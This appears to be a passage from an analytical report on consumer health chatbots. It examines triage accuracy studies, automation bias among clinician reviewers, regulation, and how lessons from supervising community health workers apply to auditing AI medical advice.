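OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a limited group in January 2026 and released it to adults across the United States in July as Health in ChatGPT. Users can connect their medical records and Apple Health data, which the chatbot can use in its answers. The early version kept these features in a separate space, but OpenAI found that more than 70% of testers' health conversations took place elsewhere in ChatGPT, so a safeguard that covered only the health space would have missed most of them.

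Other companies have similar products. Microsoft opened a waiting list for Copilot Health in March. Its consumer products answer more than 50 million health questions a day, according to *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare in the same week as ChatGPT Health (Fortune, 2026). Amazon has a Health AI assistant on its website and app (Fierce Healthcare, *Microsoft unveils Copilot Health as an AI health companion for consumers*). Apple released a health chatbot in November as part of a research study (ABC News, *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study*, 2026). Apple and its partner OpenEvidence, a clinical AI company, will examine the quality of the answers and what makes consumers trust them (Pifer Parduhn, *Apple, OpenEvidence launch conversational health AI study and app*, 2026).

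The companies involve doctors mainly in testing. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses, about one every few minutes. ChatGPT handles billions of health messages a week, or more than 100,000 a minute. The examples are meant to resemble real use, and the physicians' comments go to researchers who improve the model, not to users.

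In one of these tests, a panel of physicians compared answers by GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, with answers that other physicians had written without AI. The panel rated the model's answers higher and found that they missed fewer warning signs and omitted fewer referrals. That is encouraging, but the panel judged only written answers, so it could not tell whether a user had left out a symptom or what she did after reading the answer.

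OpenAI also runs automated monitors on live conversations. It reports that the share of health responses with a possible factual error fell by 71% in two months, but does not give the share itself. If one response in a thousand still had an error, there would be a million responses with errors in every billion.

A panel of more than 230 physicians advises Microsoft on Copilot Health, and an outside body has certified how the company manages the AI behind it. The certificate does not cover the accuracy of medical answers. Copilot Health can search for doctors who accept a user's insurance, which goes a little further than telling users to see a doctor. Both companies say their products do not replace professional care, and leave it to users to seek that care.

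### The Oxford trial

A chatbot that answers well in a test may still help people less than expected. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial at the University of Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. Participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, for example call an ambulance or see a general practitioner. The researchers assigned them to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, such as an internet search.

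The publisher's news release, Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, gives the main figures. The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3% when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. These users did no better than the control group.

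Most of the medical knowledge was lost in the conversation. Accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points for naming the condition but only 12 for choosing the action, partly because the models were not very good at the second task to begin with. Even if every participant had passed on all the facts and followed the advice, more than four in ten of their decisions about what to do would have been wrong.

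The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. Participants often gave incomplete or wrong information, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Many replies mixed good and bad suggestions, which users struggled to tell apart. Small differences in wording could change the advice completely. AAP's *Not a real doctor* reports that of two users who asked about a brain bleed, one was urged to get help immediately and the other to rest in a quiet room.

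IMCI deals with the first of these problems by requiring the nurse to ask about all four main symptoms, even if the mother mentions only one. A chatbot that answers the first message without asking questions relies on the user to know which details matter. OpenAI says its newer models are better at asking for missing information.

The trial has two important limits. First, its participants were acting out somebody else's illness. Real patients know their own symptoms better, though they may also be frightened or play them down. Second, the models date from 2024, and OpenAI told OPB that it had since corrected some of the problems (*ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, 2026). Checking that claim would require another trial with real users. Higher scores on written cases would not be enough, because the 2024 models already recognised nearly all the conditions when they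 worked alone.

Later evidence is mixed. Marvin Kopka, a psychologist and medical informatics researcher who tested several versions of ChatGPT for accuracy and consistency, still warned of shortcomings in an interview with Töpfer (*Studie*, 2026). But a study by Cotte and colleagues, summarised in Cheng's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (2026), found that an AI platform for assessing symptoms made patients less uncertain and led to more appropriate use of care. A platform designed for this one task may collect symptoms more reliably than an open conversation.

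### Testing ChatGPT Health on triage

Two days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), they wrote 60 short cases, half with and half without details such as vital signs and laboratory results. They entered each case in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced a barrier to care, and whether the message included a leading remark. ChatGPT Health had to assign each version one of four levels of urgency. The table covers the 30 cases with a single correct level.

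| Correct advice | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 128 | 35.2% | Not possible | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | Not possible |

The result in the last row led to headlines such as Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), but it comes from 64 responses about only two conditions. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, in 5 of 32. The 16 versions of each case are also so similar that they are weak evidence of how it would handle other emergencies. In a further test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic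 reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery), it missed none in 128 responses. Across all six conditions, the under-triage rate was 17%.

The asthma case shows how the errors arose. A 36-year-old had wheezed for 12 hours despite using a rescue inhaler four times. In the version with test results, carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, a sign that breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours, and in several of its explanations it mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences. It weighed a reassuring sign against a dangerous one, which CHWs' danger-sign rules forbid. The ketoacidosis errors also occurred only when the case included test results, some of which ChatGPT Health treated as reassuring.

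It was too cautious with mild illness, especially when it had only symptoms and medical history to go on, when it told 95% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that it sent none of the non-urgent patients to the emergency department, so its excess caution would mostly lead to unneeded appointments. A more cautious model would miss fewer emergencies but send even more people to the doctor unnecessarily. To reduce both errors, it would have to get better at telling serious cases from mild ones.

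When either of two levels was acceptable, 13% of responses shifted after a leading remark, compared with 3% without one. Race, gender and barriers to care had no clear effect, though the test could have missed a modest one.

The most worrying result is that ChatGPT Health did not reliably show its suicide crisis message, which is supposed to direct people at high risk to professional help. For a patient who had thought of a method of suicide, the message appeared in all 16 responses when the case described only symptoms and history, but in none when the researchers added vital signs and laboratory values. A hard stop should not depend on details that have no bearing on the danger.

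### How the question changes the score

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew that the test "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The instructions did require the chatbot to give its recommendation as a single letter, even if it would normally ask questions first.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They varied how the patient wrote and how the model had to reply.

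| Patient's message and form of reply | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original message, one letter | 81.8% | 17% |
| Everyday language, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Everyday language, free reply | 78.7% | 50% |

On the same versions of the cases, ChatGPT Health had given acceptable advice 80% of the time and under-triaged one of the four emergencies, so it was about as accurate as the other models.

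The results only partly support OpenAI's objection. In a separate experiment with the researchers' own asthma case, three models recommended emergency care every time when they could reply freely, though they mostly failed when they had to answer with a letter. On the Mount Sinai cases, however, free replies scored slightly worse overall and much worse on emergencies. Every free reply that counted as under-triage had told the patient to get care the same day. The scale had no level for this, so the scorers treated it as "within 24–48 hours". Whether these replies were dangerous depends on how long the patient can safely wait, and a person whose breathing may soon fail might not be able to wait even a few hours.

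In 60% of the free replies, the model also told the patient to seek more urgent care if she noticed or measured something further. CHWs similarly tell mothers which signs mean they should come back at once. In a real conversation the patient could report what she found, but both tests ended after one reply, so neither shows how often such a report would lead the model to correct its advice.

Both tests also used models that OpenAI has since replaced. According to the Mount Sinai log, ChatGPT Health ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model. By July OpenAI had moved free users to GPT-5.5 Instant and offered paying users GPT-5.6 Sol, which it says is stronger on health.

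### What happens after the answer

A CHW is responsible for particular households. If a child in one of them dies or goes to hospital, the CHW's supervisor can look up the last visit and ask whether she missed a danger sign. OpenAI can count the people who ask its chatbot about chest pain, but it doesn't know how many of them were having a heart attack, so it cannot work out how many heart attacks the chatbot missed. Connected medical records could help, because they might show a later hospital stay. But OpenAI describes these records as a way to personalise answers, not to check earlier ones, and many users might object to such a check.

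A community health worker refers a child to a clinic that expects such patients, though many families never complete the trip. When a chatbot advises a user to seek care, no clinic is expecting her and nobody records whether she goes.

The CHW also follows up after three days when a child has pneumonia. A chatbot user has to restart the conversation herself, and if she does not, the company cannot tell whether she recovered, found a doctor or died.

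Users do not reliably catch mistakes either. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people online, 63 of whom had used chatbots for health information. Of those 63, 12 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed the advice. Both shares were lower than for search engines, so people may have been treating chatbots with some caution, but the sample is small and chatbot use has grown greatly since. Kikuchi and colleagues found that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, but this is weak evidence of its quality, since most parents in the Mali evaluation were also satisfied with care that was often wrong.

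OpenAI's monitors look for factual errors, but the mistake in the asthma case was in the urgency of the advice. The patient really could speak in full sentences, so a monitor that checked only the facts could miss the mistake. Like an auditor who reads a CHW's register, it would also miss any symptom that the user never mentioned.

### What the rules require

In the United States, a company's obligations depend heavily on what it says its product is for. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment can count as a medical device, which may need review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before sale. Products for general wellness or information face much less scrutiny. Gizmodo reports that Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, said in early 2026 that some software can provide health information without FDA regulation. Statements like Microsoft's that Copilot Health "is not intended to diagnose,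 treat, or prevent diseases" therefore have a legal purpose.

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, generally covers health care providers, insurers and the firms that work for them, so it does not apply to many conversations with consumer chatbots. Liu and Liu explain that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, regulates these products instead, along with differing state laws on health data.

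In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection. The AI Act adds duties that depend on risk and take effect in phases, and it requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. As in the United States, a chatbot may count as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. Neither the European Union nor the United States requires a clinician to read a chatbot's answers if the company presents it as a source of general information.

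Liu and Liu argue that regulators should classify a product by what it can do. A chatbot that sorts patients by urgency would then need certification for triage even if its maker called it a wellness tool. They also propose independent audits and reports of harm. In their example of a mental health chatbot for young people, the company would respond to a critical incident by suspending the feature within 24 hours where possible and notifying regulators within 72 hours where the law requires it. Nobody has tested whether these proposals would make users safer.

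OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) asks the FDA for a clearer route to approval for consumer AI devices. It argues that the traditional disease-by-disease approach could require data on every possible disease, which it calls neither feasible nor necessary. That approach is hard to apply to a general chatbot, which has no equivalent of the CHW's short task list. But a regulator could begin with a fixed set of emergencies and require evidence that the chatbot recognises each one in ordinary conversation.

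### The case for open access

Many people who ask a chatbot about their health have no clinician to turn to, at least not at that moment. OpenAI gives the example of a woman in San Francisco whose mother in Indonesia had suddenly lost vision, which the family put down to fatigue. ChatGPT warned of dangerously high blood pressure and a possible stroke. The mother measured her blood pressure, went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. Requiring a doctor to approve such answers first could have delayed the warning.

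OpenAI's statistics support the argument less well than this case does. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations take place outside clinic hours (8 am to 5 pm). But if people wrote at random times, between 63% and 73% of conversations would fall outside those hours, depending on whether weekends count as clinic time. So although many people ask when clinics are closed, the figure doesn't show that the closure is their reason for asking. OpenAI also counted about 580,000 health messages a week from parts of the United States more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital, but these are a very small share of the billions of messages it handles worldwide.

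A better argument for chatbots is that critics often compare them with doctors, when the real alternative is an internet search or a guess. The Oxford trial made the fairer comparison, because its control group could use any source. The chatbots did no better than those sources, which undercuts the claim that they fill a gap in care, but also makes the trial weaker evidence of harm than some of the coverage suggested. The trial took place in the UK, where people have free access to general practitioners and plenty of health information in their own language, and a chatbot might help more where people have neither.

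A chatbot's overall effect depends on what it replaces. Suppose it leads people with an emergency to the right decision 80% of the time, while people on their own get it right 60% of the time and people who telephone a nurse 95%. The chatbot then prevents 20 wrong decisions for every 100 people who would have had no advice, and causes 15 for every 100 who would have called the nurse. It prevents more wrong decisions than it causes only if more than about 43% of its users in an emergency would otherwise have been on their own and the rest would have called the nurse. The numbers are invented, but they show why the same product could save lives in a district without a clinic and cause deaths in a city with a good telephone service.

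Health ministries accepted a similar argument about access when they let CHWs treat pneumonia, but they still gave the workers referral rules and supervisors. A shortage of doctors is therefore not in itself a reason to leave chatbots' health advice unchecked.

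## Where the comparison breaks down

Supervisors of community health workers expect each worker to have her own weak points, keep most of her habits from month to month, care what others think of her work, and have seen the patient. An AI system doesn't fully meet any of these expectations, so some supervision methods fail with AI and others need changing. In a few ways, though, AI is easier to check than a person.

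### Every copy makes the same mistake

A thousand CHWs make different mistakes. One miscounts breaths and another gives infants too large a dose. A supervisor can find the weakest workers and retrain them. If a thousand clinics use the same model, no copy is weaker than the rest. Suppose the model handles 65% of cases correctly, and auditors check 19 cases at each clinic and require 13 correct. About half the clinics would pass and half would fail, but only because of luck or differences between their patients.

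The same 19,000 cases are more useful if auditors pool them and sort them by type. Suppose 1% of patients have severe asthma and the model under-triages seven in eight of them, the rate at which ChatGPT Health under-triaged the one such case in its test. Auditors would find about 166 errors in the 190 pooled asthma cases. An auditor at a single clinic would usually see one such patient or none, and could mistake the error for an isolated one. The problem would also be hard to spot in the overall error rate, because these errors add less than one percentage point to it.

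Auditors can only sort by types they have thought of. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* describes an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital where it was developed but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings. Comparing sites can therefore still reveal something about a shared model, as long as nobody treats the site with the worst results like an underperforming worker.

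CHWs also share some errors, such as the wrong amoxicillin doses in Mali and the needless antibiotics for coughs in Malawi. But a mother who doubts one CHW can ask another, who may well count her child's breaths correctly, while asking a second copy of the same model is a much weaker check.

### Updates

After a year of visits, a supervisor has good reason to trust a careful CHW next month. She can infer less about a new version of a model from her experience with the previous one, because the new version is in effect a new worker. New versions are usually better on average, but not at everything. The software vendor Respan (2026) reports a test in which researchers planted a false fact in medical questions and checked whether models accepted it. GPT-5 had an error rate of 65%, compared with 53% for the older GPT-4o.

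Frequent updates also limit what an audit can show. A service that audits 100 cases a month and changes its model every three months never has more than 300 cases from any one version. Even if it finds no errors in them, by the rule of three it cannot show that the error rate is any lower than about 1%. Changes to the model's instructions can have the same effect. A service can keep the old version until the new one has passed the same tests, but a service that rents its model from another company needs a contract that allows this.

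### Morale

Supportive supervision works partly by encouraging health workers. An AI model does not get discouraged without supervisory visits, and encouraging it one week will not make it more careful the next. The trials did not separate the effect of motivation from that of teaching, so nobody knows how much of the benefit would remain when supervising a model.

Some doctors think AI's lack of a personal stake affects its decisions. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises a commentary by the physicians Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, who contrast a clinician who must answer for the result with "a system with nothing to lose". They add that a clinician who expects to see the patient again will consider what a bad outcome would do to their relationship. This is plausible, but nurses in four African countries left out danger-sign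 questions for most children despite having a stake in the outcome.

Morale still matters for the people who work with the software. Coaching at Penda Health, for example, probably helped clinicians act on more of AI Consult's red alerts. A supervisor's skill at encouraging people is more useful for coaching staff than for correcting the model.

### No direct view of the patient

A CHW can count a child's breaths, see his chest draw in, and notice that he is too sleepy to hold his head up. A chatbot has only what the user types and any records or devices she has connected. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) points out that patients may steer the model by naming the diagnosis they prefer or emphasising the symptoms that fit it. A man who is sure he has indigestion may describe his lunch in detail and leave out the pain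 in his left arm.

A doctor who reviews the conversation reads the same one-sided account the chatbot did, so her agreement is weak evidence that the advice was right, as with Utah's renewals. To find such errors, someone has to examine a sample of patients, or at least telephone them and ask open questions. This is equivalent to re-examining a CHW's patients, but may be harder to arrange because a chatbot's users could live anywhere.

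### When the reviewer is less accurate than the AI

A nurse who supervises CHWs normally knows more medicine than they do. Former White House health adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and two co-authors expect AI to reverse this. In their *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026), they argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at collecting information, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They write that where AI alone is consistently better than people alone, doctors who try to correct it will probably make care worse. There is some evidence for this from AMIE, whose reviewers worsened its diagnoses more often than they improved them.

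Other experiments partly support the argument. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing the answer and sources of an AI system called CORA. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The study's counts imply that CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors would have scored higher by always copying it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reviews three randomised trials with written cases or similar tasks. Doctors improved with AI's help in two of them, but doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in any of the three.

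These are mostly tests of single steps in care. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji responds to the *JAMA* essay by arguing that better performance on measurable steps often fails to make patients healthier, citing the Kenyan trial of AI Consult as an example. Parsons and Rodman add that there is often no single right treatment, because the choice depends on which risks the patient is willing to take. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, made a related point in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) when he denied that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine.

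A supervisor has to plan for the possibility that the AI diagnoses better than the reviewer, because the rate at which they agree would then be misleading. Suppose the AI is right in 95% of cases and the reviewer in 80%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases, the AI would be right and the reviewer wrong in 19, and the reverse would happen in four. The reviewer would report at least 23 disagreements, most of them her own mistakes. The AI would fail a pass mark of 95% agreement, and its maker could raise the score by training it to repeat the reviewers' errors.

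A better standard would be a laboratory result, the diagnosis the patient eventually received, or the judgement of several specialists. Some checks do not require the reviewer to know more than the software. For example, a clerk can mark an error if a conversation mentions convulsions and the software does not refer the child.

### Attention and automation bias

A reviewer also has to notice errors when most of the advice is sound. *Automation bias* makes this harder, and three experiments show how much it can reduce accuracy.

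*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. For half the doctors, chosen at random, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice for three cases.

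In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants in Germany, more than a third of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but its actual accuracy fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero.

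The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experiment | Accuracy with good advice | Accuracy with bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, all six cases | 84.9% | 73.3% (errors in three cases) |
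| Heart recordings | 81.5% (AI 90% right) | 58.3% (AI always wrong) |
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Mammograms, very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The adjusted gap of 14 percentage points in the Pakistani trial understates the effect of wrong advice, because it is an average over six cases and only three of those had bad advice. If the groups did equally well on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician adds that only about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger. However, current models give wrong advice in far fewer than half of such cases. The trial also had no group without AI, so it does not show whether the doctors would have done better on their own.

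Making reviewers commit to their own answer before they see the AI's is a common remedy, but it did not help when Schlicker and colleagues asked half of their participants to do it. In the last ten recordings, the participants who answered first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The initial answers of those who answered first had not become less accurate, but they gave up many correct ones. They had lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. Only one participant in eight mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse.

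A service could still use those initial answers to detect when the AI is failing, by storing them and comparing them with the AI's. If a doctor is right 75% of the time by herself and her errors are independent of the AI's, her initial answers will match those of a 90% accurate AI in 70% of cases. If the AI starts to get every case wrong, the match falls to 25%. The service would see this drop even if each doctor then changed her mind. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers, with tools that monitor many cases, may be better able to find a malfunction than a doctor treating patients under time pressure.

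Citations can make a wrong answer harder to resist. In the CORA experiment, when the doctor had been right and the AI was wrong, doctors kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought none of the sources supported the AI. They kept it in only 8 of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the support at random, but the difference is large. A rule that AI must cite its sources may therefore help reviewers most when the AI is right.

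Reviewers may also fail to notice invented facts. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) describes a study in which junior clinicians detected 15.8% of the false statements in medical information from GPT-4o, and did no better when the stakes were higher. If an AI made one serious error in 100 cases and reviewers caught 15.8% of those errors, a reviewer spending five minutes on each case would take about 53 hours to catch one. Supervisors in the Mali programme had far more errors to find on each visit, because CHWs misclassified about a third of sick children.

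Some studies found much less automation bias. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists reached harmful conclusions by adopting its errors in 12 of these. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples and dropped a correct judgement for a wrong AI one in about 7% of 560 assessments. Time pressure made the resulting errors larger but not more frequent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no sign in doctors' notes that the doctors had simply adopted the chatbot's assessments. Clinicians can also trust AI too little, as some of the Kenyan officers did when they ignored good alerts.

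The figure for lung pathology is low partly because the AI was rarely wrong. The number of harmful errors depends on how often the AI errs and how often people accept its errors, so a better model reduces harm even if its reviewers become less attentive. A better model also gives reviewers less practice in finding mistakes.

CHWs who use AI may be especially trusting of it. *How Do You Explain ChatGPT to a Community Health Worker?* (Vota, 2025) describes a study in rural Uttar Pradesh, India, where CHWs watched a video of an app diagnosing pneumonia. One said, "The app is a machine, hence it is trustworthy." When asked what they would do about a wrong diagnosis, 12 said they would run the app two or three more times. If the model repeats its errors, rerunning it would probably confirm the mistake.

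### Who answers for the advice

A CHW usually lives near her patients. If she treats a child badly, his parents can find her, and her employer can retrain or dismiss her. Parents are poor judges of clinical quality, but this pressure still gives her some reason to follow a supervisor's corrections. A supervisor who finds a fault in a chatbot cannot fix it unless the company that runs it acts.

In practice, responsibility often falls on the clinician who uses the software. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, give the example of a specialist who thinks a thyroid lump is harmless when an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she overrules it, she has to document her reasons and may be liable if the AI was right. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* warns that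 doctors could take the legal blame for software while doing little more than quickly checking its output.

This arrangement gives the developer less reason to fix errors and the doctor more reason to go along with the AI. Holding the developer responsible for faults that no reasonable reviewer could catch would be fairer and probably safer. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* argues that patients should also be able to find out who answers for an AI-assisted decision and to ask that person to reconsider it. A CHW's patients usually know who that person is, but Axios reports that liability for AI remains largely unaddressed.

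### Where AI is easier to supervise

A chatbot can keep a complete record of the conversation, whereas the registers in Malawi could not show whether CHWs had overlooked danger signs or just not written them down. With a transcript, an auditor can see whether the software asked about convulsions and what the parent replied. But the transcript omits what the patient kept to herself, and Ashoo warns that a model's explanation of its advice may not accurately describe how it reached that advice.

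Tests of AI are also easy to repeat. A CHW would remember a written case after seeing it 16 times, but researchers could give ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each case, changing one detail at a time. This is how they found that adding laboratory values could make the suicide crisis message disappear. An audit of the Burkina Faso nurses would have needed about 1,600 children to include 30 with danger signs. Someone testing an AI model can write 300 danger-sign cases, run them in an afternoon and run them again after every update, which removes much of the problem with new versions. The tester should keep some cases secret so that the developer cannot train the model on them. Even then, good results on written cases do not guarantee good advice to real users, as the Oxford trial showed.

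The greatest advantage of AI may be that a developer can correct every copy at once. The Red Cross programme in Mali had to retrain its CHWs through supervisors, some of whom needed the training too. A developer who finds that a chatbot gives the wrong dose can correct it for all users the same day. A bad correction spreads just as fast, so it is safer to run the full set of tests and release the change to a small share of users before everyone else.

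### How much to rely on clinicians' review

The legal scholar Nicholson Price wants health systems to rely less on individual clinicians. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) argues that doctors are poorly prepared to ensure that AI is safe for each patient. His best argument, which he made to Michigan Law, is that a tool that can do an eye specialist's work loses its value in places without one if a specialist must check each result. For now, he would give clinicians limited and clearly defined tasks, with training and continuous monitoring of how well people and AI perform together. In the longer term, he would have regulators test AI with minimal clinical oversight, as it would operate in a clinic without experts, and then audit random samples.

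The automation bias experiments support Price's view of reviewers, but his alternative depends on monitoring that is still weak. He acknowledges in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (2026) that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. Random samples also miss most rare errors, as the figures for Utah's third phase showed, and a later audit cannot help a patient who needs an immediate correction. Reviewers who miss many errors still catch some, and AMIE's reviewers, for example, consistently removed invented details.

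According to Duke Health's *Comment*, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen would keep clinicians' review only if the reviewer knows the system, has time to assess its output, has the authority to challenge it, and can intervene in practice. The case for this position is that many reviews fail because one of these conditions is missing. CHW supervision shows the same pattern. Clinic staff in Morogoro had authority over their CHWs but no time to visit them, and supervisors in Mali visited but could not count breaths reliably. Similarly, AMIE's reviewers could not telephone the patient.

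The Pakistani trial suggests the four conditions may not be enough. Its doctors had been trained in AI, had more than 12 minutes for each case, and made the final diagnosis themselves, yet bad advice still misled them. Defenders of the conditions could answer that the doctors knew about AI in general but not how often this system was wrong. But the German participants were given a specific accuracy figure, and it was false for most of the experiment. Knowing the system would therefore have to mean knowing its recent results for the type of case under review, which only an organisation with good audits can supply.

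Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that clinicians' review is more symbolic than protective, for reasons that matter most in poorer countries. In a *Lancet* viewpoint that Pakenham-Walsh (2026) summarises for the health information forum HIFA, they write that models that assume constant human availability are "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" where clinicians have very many patients. Waiting for a doctor's approval can harm a child who needs treatment now. They also argue that a single reviewer will miss harms concentrated in particular groups of patients, which may be visible only across many cases. They would make the organisations that design and deploy AI liable, and give communities the authority to suspend harmful systems.

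To use that authority well, communities, like the villagers in the Ugandan trial, would need data on performance. In this case, the data would be independent audit results in a form that people without medical training can use.

A shortage of clinicians also does not rule out supervision altogether. CHW programmes operate in the countries the viewpoint describes, with supervisors who are absent on most days. An AI service could likewise rely on fixed referral rules and later audits for most cases, and reserve its clinicians' time for patients for whom a mistake would be serious and whose treatment can safely wait for review.

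## A supervision plan for an AI triage service, in numbers

Suppose a health ministry launches a chatbot that handles 10,000 consultations a day. It asks patients about their symptoms and tells them to go to hospital at once, see a clinician within a few days, or stay at home. At six minutes each, reading every conversation would take clinicians 1,000 hours a day, so the ministry has to choose which ones they read. The parts of the plan below come from the programmes and pilots already described. Every figure in the table is an assumption.

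| Assumption | Figure |
|---|---|
| Consultations a day | 10,000 |
| Emergencies among them | 100 |
| Cases that hard stops send to a clinician | 800 (8%), including 90 emergencies |
| Emergencies missed among the other 9,200 cases | 10 |
| Time to review one case | 6 minutes |
| Reviewing time in one clinician's shift | 6 hours |

### Escalation and the review queue

The software asks about a fixed list of hard stops in every conversation and, as with CHWs' danger signs, escalates the case if any one is present. A request for a human is also a hard stop, as it is at Legion. In its May 2026 memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed this method for blood thinner renewals. Before each refill, the software would ask about bleeding, signs of a brain haemorrhage, new painkillers and planned procedures, and a single "yes" would send the case to a doctor.

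The software tells a patient with an obvious danger sign to go to hospital immediately, and a clinician then phones to check that she can get there. Other escalated patients wait for the clinician's answer. These clinicians, unlike AMIE's reviewers, can phone patients. They must speak to a patient before lowering the urgency of a danger-sign case.

Reviewing 800 cases a day at six minutes each takes 80 hours. This requires 14 clinicians on duty and about 19 full-time staff to cover a seven-day week, before allowing for leave. The six minutes is 60% of an assumed ten-minute consultation, the ratio Google's AMIE study found. If one case in 15 then needs a full consultation, as in that study, that adds nearly nine hours a day.

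The ministry can change the workload by making the hard stops broader or narrower, for example by including all chest pain or only chest pain with breathlessness. The figures for missed emergencies in this table are also assumptions.

| Share escalated | Review hours a day | Clinicians on duty | Emergencies missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 9 | 20 |
| 8% | 80 | 14 | 10 |
| 12% | 120 | 20 | 6 |
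| 20% | 200 | 34 | 4 |

Each further emergency takes longer to find. Going from 5% to 8% takes three extra hours of review per additional emergency caught, going from 8% to 12% takes ten, and going from 12% to 20% takes 40. At an assumed $100 an hour, even the last step costs $4,000 per additional emergency, which many health systems would pay. Finding 34 clinicians a day may be harder than paying them, especially in places that opened the service because they lacked clinicians.

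Fear of lawsuits could also make reviewers reluctant to overrule an escalation. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56% sided with the patient. That rose to 73% if an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 49% if people also knew that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. In this plan 710 of the 800 escalations are false alarms, so the ministry should publish that figure.

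Daily averages hide the busiest hours. If six clinicians are on duty in the evening and clear 60 cases an hour while 80 arrive, 60 patients will be waiting after three hours, and the newest will face an hour's delay. A better rota could fix that, but it could not absorb a lasting rise in escalations to 12%. At that rate, 1,200 cases would arrive each day, 14 clinicians could clear 840, and the backlog would grow by 360 a day.

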